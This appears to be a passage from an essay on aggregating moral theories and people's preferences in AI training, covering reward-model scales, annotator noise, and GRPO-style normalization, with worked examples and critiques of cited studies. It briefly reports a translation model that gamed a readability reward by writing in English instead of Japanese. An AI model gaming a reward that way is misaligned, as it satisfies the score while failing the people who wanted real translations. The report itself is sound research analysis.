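Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, propose adjusting credences to the situation. A robot with little computing power may predict consequences badly, so they give utilitarianism less weight when applying it depends on such predictions. The adjustment can differ from one option to the next.

In their example, the robot is in a burning hospital during a blockade. It can save a store of insulin in the left room or a patient in the right room. Act utilitarianism, with 60 per cent credence, judges each act by its consequences. Two-level utilitarianism, with 40 per cent, follows a rule to save lives and calculates consequences only where it has no rule. The robot multiplies a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever it relies on calculation, then rescales the credences for each option to add up to 1:

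| | Left: credence | Left: value | Right: credence | Right: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

A robot that weighs two moral theories can enter the room on the right even though both theories prefer the one on the left. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen whenever the context can produce any set of credences and the method is sensitive enough to them. If one theory assigns the worse option a higher value than another theory assigns the better option, the robot will choose the worse option when nearly all the weight goes to the first theory in evaluating the worse option and to the second in evaluating the better one.

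Szabo and Modgil compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined figures. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men within departments but a lower rate overall, because they applied more often to departments that admitted few people. They conclude that the robot's choice is not necessarily a mistake.

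The comparison is unconvincing because an admission rate has a real zero and a utility function does not. When credences in the theories differ between options, a constant added to one theory's utilities no longer cancels out. For example, subtracting 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's values leaves its preferences unchanged, but the totals become 1 and 0, so the robot goes left. Poor predictions are also a reason to doubt what utilitarianism recommends in this case rather than the theory itself, and its expected values can already take that doubt into account.

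### Language models

Only small research projects appear to have used variance voting in machines. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained copies of DeBERTa, a language model that is small by current standards, on examples about utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They then divided each model's scores by the standard deviation of those scores and added the results with equal weights. On a test of everyday moral judgements, the combination was right 82.3 per cent of the time, compared with 71.5 to 77.1 per cent for the separate models.

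This is weak evidence for variance voting, because Takeshita and colleagues did not compare it with a plain average or a majority vote. Bogosian had suggested computing the standard deviation over a representative list of actions, but Takeshita's group found such a list hard to choose and used only the actions at hand. They also asked three doctoral students in philosophy to judge the method's choices between pairs of actions, and the students agreed with 14 out of 16. But when the theories have equal credences, computing the standard deviation over only two actions reduces the method to a majority vote.

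Several projects from 2025 use other rules. The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets the people responsible for a system rank moral theories by priority, with ties allowed, so the theories don't need a common unit. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combines several language models' ratings of how acceptable an action is. It gives more weight to models it estimates to be reliable, and adjusts models whose ratings are far from the consensus.

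Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, come closest to Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments. They had GPT-4o-mini score actions from the standpoint of five ethical outlooks and used the combined scores to train agents on two simple tasks. In one, a robot fetches milk and should soothe crying babies without waking sleeping ones. They combined the scores with a method for merging readings from several sensors, which gives less weight to a source that conflicts with the others. This method did better on most of the ethical goals than a majority vote, the highest score or the mean, but they did not test variance voting.

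A moral theory may be right even if it disagrees with all the others, whereas a sensor that does so is probably broken. Reducing a theory's weight because it disagrees goes against the principle of equal say. The scores also represent belief that an action is best, not the strength of the reasons for it, so an outlook on which one route is certain to be slightly better can count for more than one on which another route is probably far better.

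## Why annotators' reward scales cannot be read from their choices

Developers of language models usually learn people's preferences by asking annotators which of two responses they prefer. They use the answers to train a reward model, which tends to score preferred responses higher, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. When annotators disagree, the reward model combines their preferences, which gives each annotator a scale factor even if nobody chose it.

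### From choices to rewards

The usual method relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two responses have rewards r(a) and r(b), the probability that someone chooses a is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(a) − r(b)]))

In the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal rewards are each chosen half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is chosen 73 per cent of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 is chosen 88 per cent of the time. These probabilities follow if people perceive each response's reward with a random error, drawn from a Gumbel distribution of fixed spread, and choose whichever response seems better. A developer fits the model by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

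Adding a constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), this constant is all that choices leave open, provided chains of wins connect every response to every other. So the method seems to provide what von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles could not, a utility function with a definite unit. But the unit comes from the assumed size of the errors. If a person's utilities are u and their errors have size q, which we can call their noise level, then

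P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[u(a) − u(b)]/q))

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) points out that multiplying the utilities and the noise level q by the same positive number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Choices therefore reveal only the product of how strongly someone prefers option a and how consistently they choose, where consistency is 1/q. An annotator with a utility gap of 1 and a noise level of 0.5 chooses option a 88 per cent of the time, and so does one with a gap of 8 and a noise level of 4.

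*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) raises a similar objection about comparisons between different pairs of responses, because improvements of very different importance can produce the same choice frequencies. For example, nearly everyone would choose a response without a spelling mistake over a response with one, and nearly everyone would also choose a response giving a safe dose of a medicine over one giving a lethal dose.

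If we fit the model to each person separately, the reward gap at which a person chooses the better response 73 per cent of the time counts as 1 for everybody. This is close to the rule based on just-noticeable differences and has the same weakness.

### Two annotators in one pool

Suppose Pia and Ravi compare three responses to the same question, and their utilities really are on a common scale:

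| | Brief | Balanced | Detailed | Noise level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pia | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ravi | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum | 2 | 5 | 4 | |

Pia has mild preferences but chooses carefully. She picks the brief response over the balanced one 88 per cent of the time and over the detailed one 98 per cent of the time. Ravi has stronger preferences but chooses carelessly, so he still picks the brief response over either of the others 27 per cent of the time. If they compare each pair equally often and the developer pools their choices, the fitted rewards are about 0.71 for the brief response, 0.60 for the balanced one and 0 for the detailed one. The brief response gets the highest reward, although it has the lowest total utility.

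When every pair appears equally often, the pooled fit ranks responses by their average win rate. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes pooling as equivalent to the Borda rule for this kind of reason. If people's gaps are small compared with their noise, the win rate rises almost in proportion to u/q, so each person's scale factor is roughly 1/q. If the gaps are large, the win rate is already close to 100 per cent, and a larger gap barely raises it. A pool of perfectly consistent annotators therefore gives an ordinary Borda count.

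If the data record who made each choice, the developer can fit Pia's and Ravi's rewards separately and then divide each by its standard deviation:

| | Brief | Balanced | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pia, fitted | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Ravi, fitted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Pia, equal variance | 2.45 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Ravi, equal variance | 0 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Sum | 2.45 | 3.35 | 2.12 |

The balanced response now wins. A person's fitted rewards and their standard deviation both contain the factor 1/q, so dividing one by the other removes it, and Ravi no longer loses influence by being careless. (This requires his noise level to be the same in every comparison.)

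But the division also removes strength of preference. Pia and Ravi would make exactly the same choices if they both had a noise level of 1 and their true utilities equaled the fitted ones. In that case the brief response would have the highest total, and rescaling would pick the wrong response. The developer can't tell the two cases apart, and has to assume either that Pia and Ravi care equally about the three responses or that they should have an equal say even if they don't.

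Many datasets don't even allow a separate fit for each annotator. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that enough repeated comparisons from one set of utilities would recover them up to a constant, but that grouping users is hopeless when the comparisons are unlabelled and each user may provide only one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeats per user and context are enough to rank models by average utility. It uses the Bradley-Terry model for each user, so it averages utilities that are measured in units of each user's noise.

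### An early encounter with the problem

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, while building reward models that adapt to individual users. Their method infers a short numerical description of a user's tastes from a few of that user's choices, then uses it to predict rewards. The predicted rewards were on vastly different scales for different users, which made training harder and obscured where users disagreed.

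Rewards of 100 and 50 fit a choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0, because the gap is 50 both times. This example changes only the zero, but the size of the gap can also be hard to recover. Suppose a user always chooses a over b. If a's reward is 10 higher than b's, the predicted probability of this choice is 99.995 per cent, so the data are almost no help in telling a gap of 10 from one of 50.

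Poddar and colleagues replaced each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that response to others in the data. Pia's scores would be 0.93, 0.50 and 0.07, and Ravi's 0.27, 0.62 and 0.62. Agents trained on such scores did better in simulated navigation and object-moving tasks.

The new scale is a convention, and it does not give people equal influence. Every score lies between 0 and 1, but Ravi's scores span only 0.35 while Pia's span 0.86, because his choices are noisier. Adding their scores puts the brief response first, by 1.20 to 1.12, as in the pooled result. Poddar and colleagues wanted to serve each user separately, so this is a problem only for someone who uses the scores to make a joint decision.

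### Predicting the scale from a person's traits

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that all annotators share one reward function r but differ in a scale factor that depends on their traits x:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−σ(x)[r(a) − r(b)]))

They fitted the model to 42,306 pairs of responses from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the output of language models. They interpret σ(x) as rationality. They estimate that it is 0.283 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group, 0.203 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, and 0.079 lower for people unsure whether they had used one directly.

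The data are equally compatible with older annotators caring more. The factor may also measure agreement with the majority. Because all annotators share one reward function, someone with unusual tastes gets a low factor, and someone with opposite tastes gets a negative one, which Liu and colleagues describe as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. If the other annotators were all like Pia, Ravi would look irrational for wanting detail.

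The unit is a convention here too, because doubling r and halving σ for everyone would fit the data equally well. Liu and colleagues rule this out by fixing the coefficient of one trait at 1. Their method then estimates relative noise levels if everyone wants the same things equally strongly, but it does not recover how strongly anyone wants them.

### Absolute anchors

Another approach adds judgements about single responses. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, which represents disagreement about it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then

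P(a over b) = Φ([r(a) − r(b)] / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Multiplying every r and s by the same number leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't fix the scale.

Fang and colleagues therefore label whether each response exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one, and prove that the probabilities of these two labels determine both the mean r and the standard deviation s. If a response exceeds the low threshold 84 per cent of the time and the high one 50 per cent of the time, its mean is at the high threshold, one standard deviation above the low one. In that case, r and s are both 1 if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and both 10 if the thresholds are 0 and 10.

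The unit is thus the distance between the thresholds, which comes from outside the annotators' choices. Fang and colleagues set the thresholds at fixed quantiles of scores from another reward model or from a language model acting as a judge. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge and MultiPref as the training data, accuracy on the RewardBench test rose from 71.7 per cent for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to 80.4 per cent, but accuracy on the PPE-P test fell from 59.3 to 58.2 per cent. Some of the improvement on RewardBench may come from the judge's information about quality, which the ordinary model did not receive, rather than from the fixed scale.

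In this method, s is defined for each response rather than each person, so the anchors fix a conventional unit for the group. Pia and Ravi could each be asked to use the same thresholds, but comparing their scales would require assuming that the step from acceptable to excellent is worth the same to both. The dollar rule requires the same assumption about a dollar.

### Margins that fix the unit

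Some annotators also record how strongly they prefer a response. Khorasani and colleagues turn this strength into a margin m by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the other's. They do so within direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each comparison gets the score

[r(a) − r(b) − m] / q

where q is now a scale for the prompt, not for the annotator. Suppose the margins are 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c, and 3 for a over c. Adding the scores of the first two comparisons and subtracting that of the last cancels all the rewards and leaves 1/q, so the scores determine the scale. If the last margin were 2, nothing would be left and q could take any value.

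Khorasani and colleagues prove the general result that the scores determine q if and only if no set of numbers, one for each response, has differences equal to all the margins. Oddly, this means that strengths that fit together perfectly, such as 1, 1 and 2, give no information about the scale.

Most prompts had only one pair of responses, which is never enough to determine q, so the researchers trained a small network to predict q from the prompt and kept its output between 1/2 and 2. On 800 test prompts, their best model won 65.3 per cent of comparisons with an ordinary DPO model, as judged by a reward model, while a version with a constant q won 56.6 per cent. The learned scale seems useful for training, but Khorasani and colleagues do not claim that it equals the true noise level, since it may also reflect errors in the preliminary models they used to estimate it.

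The margins are equally spaced by assumption. Using them to compare people requires assuming that one annotator's "much better" is worth the same as another's. So the unit that known margins fix is a convention, even where the theorem applies.

### Correcting individual ratings

Ratings from 0 to 100 seem to contain the strengths that choices conceal, but people use such scales differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models a person's rating as

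rating = αr + β + error

where r is a shared reward model's score, β is the person's offset, and α is the number of rating points they give per unit of reward. Estimates of α and β from a few ratings are unreliable, so the method, per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, moves them towards the population's average. A person's own estimate gets the weight

τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance between people and V is the variance of the estimation error. If the two are equal, the result is halfway between the person's estimate and the average. With more ratings V falls, and the person's own estimate counts for more.

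Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters with 6 to 144 ratings each. Compared with using one slope and offset for everyone, it cut the typical error in predicting unseen ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.58 per cent. Predictions improved for 71.9 per cent of raters and got worse for the rest. The model still ordered 68.3 per cent of pairs correctly, the same as before, because a straight line with a positive slope never changes the order of responses.

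Correcting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46 per cent, while correcting the slopes alone reduced it by 0.74 per cent. But offsets cancel when we add people's utilities and compare options, so only the slopes could serve as scale factors.

A rater's slope does not measure strength of preference either. If Ravi's ratings differ by 20 points where Pia's differ by 10, he may care twice as much or just use more of the scale. Disagreeing with the shared model also lowers a rater's slope. PEBS recovers how someone uses the rating scale relative to the shared model, so treating corrected ratings as comparable utilities is again a convention.

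Raj's results are also evidence against using demographic traits in place of a person's own ratings. Of six traits, only gender had a clear effect, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in offsets.

### Ranking whole policies

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, do without a unit. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes the set of all policies a solid shape with a volume. A person's score for a policy is the share of this volume occupied by policies they like less. Rescaling someone's rewards doesn't change which policies they prefer, so it doesn't change the scores. Several voting rules can use them:

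- **Borda.** Choose the policy with the highest total score.
- **Approval.** Choose the policy that the most people place in, say, their top 10 per cent.
- **Max-quantile.** Make the lowest score as high as possible.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always scores at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, with everyone, and that no higher score can be guaranteed. But finding the best policy is NP-hard for approval with a cut-off above the top eighth, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

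In one test of the rules, an agent could inspect one of five warehouses at a time. When each of five people cared about a different warehouse, summing their rewards gave very unequal results, with a Gini index of 0.44, where 0 is perfect equality. Borda and max-quantile both scored about 0.02.

This comparison is less favourable to the voting rules than it looks. The researchers multiplied people's penalties by random amounts and then measured the outcomes after range normalization, so the multipliers affected the plain sum but not the measure. If the multipliers represented real differences in how much people cared, a utilitarian would want them to affect the sum. A better comparison would have been with a sum of range-normalized rewards, which the experiment did not include.

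Giving up the unit also loses information about each person's own preferences. Suppose there is one state with three actions, and Pia cares only about how often the agent takes the first. She prefers a policy that takes it half the time to 75 per cent of all policies. Going from never to half the time therefore raises her score by 0.75, while going from half the time to always raises it by only 0.25, although she values the two steps equally.

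The scores also depend on how one lists the actions. If a fourth action duplicates the second, the policy that takes Pia's favourite half the time now beats 87.5 per cent of the others. The volume acts as a reference measure, so this method also has the problem of clones.

### People who label more

Pooling also gives people unequal influence because users contribute in proportion to their data, as Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. In their PRISM test set, the number of pairs per user ranged from 8 to 32. When gaps are small compared with noise, a person who makes n comparisons has a scale factor of roughly n/q.

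In the three-response example, the balanced response wins the pooled fit if Ravi makes 300 comparisons for every 200 of Pia's. Equal variance produced the same winner, but here the result changes only because Ravi did more work. A developer who knows who made each choice can remove this effect by dividing each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons that person made, but the factor of 1/q remains.

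Removing that factor as well requires a reliable estimate of each person's utilities, and current data may not provide one. Eldagla and colleagues split each user's reward function into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation. On Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, removing all the deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though half of the 200 users had at least 225 pairs. The method did find individual differences in artificial data, where a user's own reward function was about 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. Real annotators may still want different things, but their differences may be weaker than those in the artificial data or take another form. If a developer can't reliably estimate these differences, dividing by a person's standard deviation will mostly rescale the group's preferences.

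## Dividing rewards by their spread when training on several people's preferences

A common way to train a language model on rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and GRPO gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

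Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push.

GRPO's advantages are z-scores, so GRPO is a form of variance normalization. It is a narrow form, because it computes a new scale for each prompt from the answers to that prompt alone. The reference measure is the model's own distribution over answers, so an answer the model rarely writes seldom affects the spread, and the scale changes as the model learns.

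### Small differences at full size

Suppose the model writes four answers to each of two prompts:

| | Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 | 0.005 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

Dividing each prompt's rewards by their spread makes a difference of 0.01 on one prompt count as much as a difference of 1 on another. GRPO does this, so it can train a model as strongly against a spelling mistake as against recommending a lethal dose of medicine. The division doesn't change the order of the answers to each prompt, but all the prompts train the same model, so it affects which prompts the model learns most from.

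*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents dividing by the spread as a benefit because it makes advantages independent of the range of rewards on each prompt. That is useful if the ranges mean nothing. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) objects that the division discards information about quality that graded rewards carry. In its experiment, subtracting the mean and multiplying by a fixed number led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards than dividing by the spread did.

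A related criticism concerns rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a share p of the answers is right, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), the same formula that made Fay's riding school count for more than Gus's buses. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call the result a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard prompts get larger scale factors. With eight answers, the figures are:

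| Right answers | Scale factor | Average size of advantage, undivided | Average size of advantage, divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 or 7 | 3.02 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 0 or 8 | None | 0 | 0 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes GRPO as putting most emphasis on prompts that are almost decided. This is true of the one odd answer in a group of eight, whose advantage is 2.65 in size, compared with 1 for each answer in an evenly split group. But the average size of the advantages across the whole group is still smaller than in an evenly split one, because dividing by the spread narrows the difference without removing it.

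Liu, Chen and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a variant that drops the division and removes a separate bias related to answer length. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that a third method, DAPO, discards groups in which every answer has the same reward.

For right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the spread seems to matter little. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that the average scale factor was only about 17 per cent larger for a group of hard prompts than for easy ones. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), Dr. GRPO beat the standard method by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points in two short runs on school mathematics, about as much as repeated runs differ. However, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that the division generally hurt final performance on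 an arithmetic puzzle.

### One vote out of forty

The effect can be much larger when the reward is an average of many people's views. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train models to recommend films, books and music, using Reddit requests that several people answered. One possible reward for a title is the share of those people who suggested it.

Suppose forty people answered, and only one of the model's eight lists contains a title that any of them suggested. If one person suggested it, the rewards are 1/40 and seven zeros. If all forty did, the rewards are 1 and seven zeros. The successful list has an advantage of 2.65 in both cases, so a suggestion from one person has the same effect as the same suggestion from all forty.

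Li and colleagues instead give a title a reward of 1 if anyone suggested it. This keeps the scale factor within a narrow range, but it treats a title with one vote the same as a title with forty, even when both appear in the same group. They chose this reward to make training efficient. Their baseline rewards each list against one randomly drawn person's suggestions, and the 0-or-1 reward reached the same quality in 25 to 53 per cent of the steps. The averaged reward did about as well once they controlled the length of the lists, and dividing by each group's standard deviation helped both rewards, so the worst case, though real, need not spoil training.

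### Adding first or normalizing first

When there are several rewards, the usual practice is to add them and then normalize the sum. The alternative is to normalize each reward and then add. Suppose one reward is 0 or 1, the other is 0 or 10, and the model's four answers cover every combination:

| Answer | First reward | Second reward | Add, then normalize | Normalize, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
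| a | 0 | 0 | −1.09 | −2 |
| b | 1 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 10 | 1.09 | 2 |

If we add the rewards before normalizing, the second reward counts ten times as much as the first, and training discourages b and encourages c. Dividing the sum by its standard deviation can't correct this, because it shrinks both rewards by the same factor. If we normalize each reward before adding, b and c tie.

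*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) recommends normalizing each reward before adding them. It measures a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. When uncorrelated rewards are added before normalization, this correlation is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the sum, which gives 0.10 and 0.995 in the example. Normalizing K uncorrelated rewards separately gives each a correlation of 1/√K, or 0.71 for two rewards.

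The equality depends on the rewards being uncorrelated. If two of three rewards are identical and the third is uncorrelated with them, the same theorem gives correlations of 0.89 for the identical pair and 0.45 for the third. So when the rewards represent people, two people with the same tastes move training towards what they want, as they would in a vote.

Ichihara and colleagues tested the method on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. With ordinary GRPO, one model discovered that it could avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English. A separate language model then compared each trained model's translations with those of the original model:

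| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

On translation into Chinese, 68.7 per cent of the same model's outputs were not in Chinese after GRPO, compared with 5.6 per cent after MO-GRPO. But the readability reward caused much of the problem. When the researchers added a penalty for writing in another language, the figures fell to 1.2 per cent for GRPO and 0.6 per cent for MO-GRPO, and MO-GRPO's lead in the comparison with the original model shrank to 74.0 per cent against GRPO's 71.5.

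They also tried scaling each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation from older translation data. This prevented the problem almost as well, which suggests that the rewards need sensible relative scales but not a new scale for every prompt. However, the statistics differ between kinds of text, so a scale from one dataset may not suit another.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for normalizing each reward separately. Suppose the model writes two answers and there are two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one answer earns both rewards and the other earns neither, adding the rewards before normalizing produces the same advantages as if the better answer had earned only one. Normalizing each reward before adding makes the advantages twice as large when the better answer earns both as when it earns one.

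They trained a small model to call software tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for correct calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for the right format. These are averages over five runs:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The failure without the division is surprising, because both versions of GRPO weigh the two rewards the same way within a prompt. A possible explanation is that in some groups, the answers differ only in format. The division scales up that difference so that these groups have the same spread as the others. Without it, they have little effect compared with groups whose correctness rewards differ by several points.

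GDPO also did better on most math tests, where the second reward was for staying within a length limit, though GRPO was slightly more accurate in four of the fifteen comparisons. Under both methods, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness at first declined. Giving the rewards equal influence on each update did not produce equal progress, because the length reward was much easier to earn. Halving the weight on the length reward hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit. Giving that reward only to correct answers was more effective.

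### Step size and relative weight

Dividing all rewards by the same number changes how far the model moves at each step, but not whose preferences prevail. GDPO does this in its last stage, dividing the summed normalized rewards by their standard deviation across the whole batch of prompts. It does so only for stability, because training occasionally failed without this step.

Fairness depends on the ratio between different people's divisors, and normalizing each reward separately changes that ratio. Yet the two papers justify separate normalization mainly by its effects on training. Ichihara and colleagues list equal weighting as a limitation of their method, because a developer may care more about safety than style. That is reasonable for format or length rewards, since fairness doesn't require weighting them equally. Fairness may require weighting people equally, but better translations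 are not evidence that it does.

Applying either method to people's rewards would also bring back the faults of narrow scales. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per prompt, dividing by the spread keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. In that case, normalizing each person's rewards separately would amount to a majority vote on every prompt.

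### A separate scale for each group of users

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, do make a claim about fairness. They argue that GRPO draws training towards dominant preferences and suppresses those of minorities. Their method, P-GRPO, sorts users into groups with similar preferences and keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the rewards each group has received. An answer for a user in group g then has the advantage

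(reward − μ_g) / σ_g

This scale is broader than GRPO's. If the two prompts in the first table came from the same group of users, the difference of 1 would still count a hundred times as much as the difference of 0.01, though different groups would have the same overall spread.

However, the argument against GRPO is weaker than it first appears. In the paper's own formula, the model writes each set of answers for one user, so GRPO's mean and standard deviation don't mix the rewards of different users. The paper also gives an example with right-or-wrong rewards, in which three groups of users have success rates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. The average size of the advantage under GRPO is 0.6, 0.6 and 1, which Wang and colleagues regard as unfair to the first two groups. But P-GRPO divides by the same √(p(1 − p)) and produces the same three numbers. (Liu, Chen and colleagues criticized the division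 for giving such extreme cases too much weight, not too little.)

Pooling rewards from different prompts creates a problem for P-GRPO. A group's rewards may differ a lot between prompts but little between the answers to each prompt, as with Eve, who liked every summer event and no winter one. The group then has little influence because its σ is large. P-GRPO also does not change how many prompts each group contributes, so a group with ten times as many prompts still has ten times as many updates.

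The main experiment used the viewing histories of about 6,000 people. A model saw a user's profile and recent films, then picked the next film from a short list:

| Training | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst groups |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Scale for each group, from the current batch only | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
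| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Poddar and colleagues developed variational preference learning. P-GRPO's improvement in accuracy over GRPO was statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers assigned users to groups at random, so the grouping itself seems to help. The gap between groups narrowed by only about one point. The model also had information about which user it was serving and could give each user a different film, so the experiment doesn't test whether P-GRPO would be fair when everyone has to receive the same answer.

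### Raising the lowest reward

Another way to protect minorities is to replace the sum. Methods such as MaxMin-RLHF (2024) train a model to make the reward of the worst-off group as large as possible. If R_g is the average reward of group g, the aim is to maximize

the minimum of R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ

This is close to the aim of the equal-gains rule and, like Rawls's principle, it needs a common zero as well as a common unit. Suppose Tess and Umar must share one answer:

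| Answer | Tess | Umar | Lower of the two | Tess, normalized | Umar, normalized | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 9.00 | 2 | 1.22 | −1.22 | −1.22 |
| Mixed | 1 | 9.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Technical | 0 | 9.02 | 0 | −1.22 | 1.22 | −1.22 |

With the original numbers, Tess is always worse off and the plain answer wins. Multiplying her rewards by ten makes the mixed answer win, and adding ten to them makes the technical answer win. We could not tell from her choices which numbers are right.

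Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, meet this problem when they use several reward models to choose among answers that a language model has already written. Because the reward models have different scales, they first subtract each one's mean over the answers to the prompt and divide by its standard deviation. They then combine the resulting values v₁ to v_M with a soft minimum:

−(1/γ) ln[(e^(−γv₁) + … + e^(−γv_M)) / M]

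When γ is close to zero, the result is nearly the average of the values, and when γ is large, it is nearly the lowest value. For values of 1 and −1, the result is −0.43 if γ is 1 and −0.86 if γ is 5.

With three reward models, this method chose a better answer than selection by mean reward in 278 of 500 comparisons and a worse one in 49. The same reward models were used to choose and judge the answers, so this is weak evidence that people would agree.

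The normalization is a sensible way to keep one reward model from dominating because of its units, but it would be harder to defend as a way to find the worst-off person. After normalization, zero is each person's average over the available answers, so the "worst off" person is the one furthest below their own average, regardless of how well they are doing overall. In the table, normalization makes the mixed answer win, although that answer leaves Tess worse off by 1 and Umar better off by 0.01.

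A developer could instead measure each group's gain over the model before training. That would set the zero point of each group's scale, as the disagreement point does in bargaining, but not its unit.
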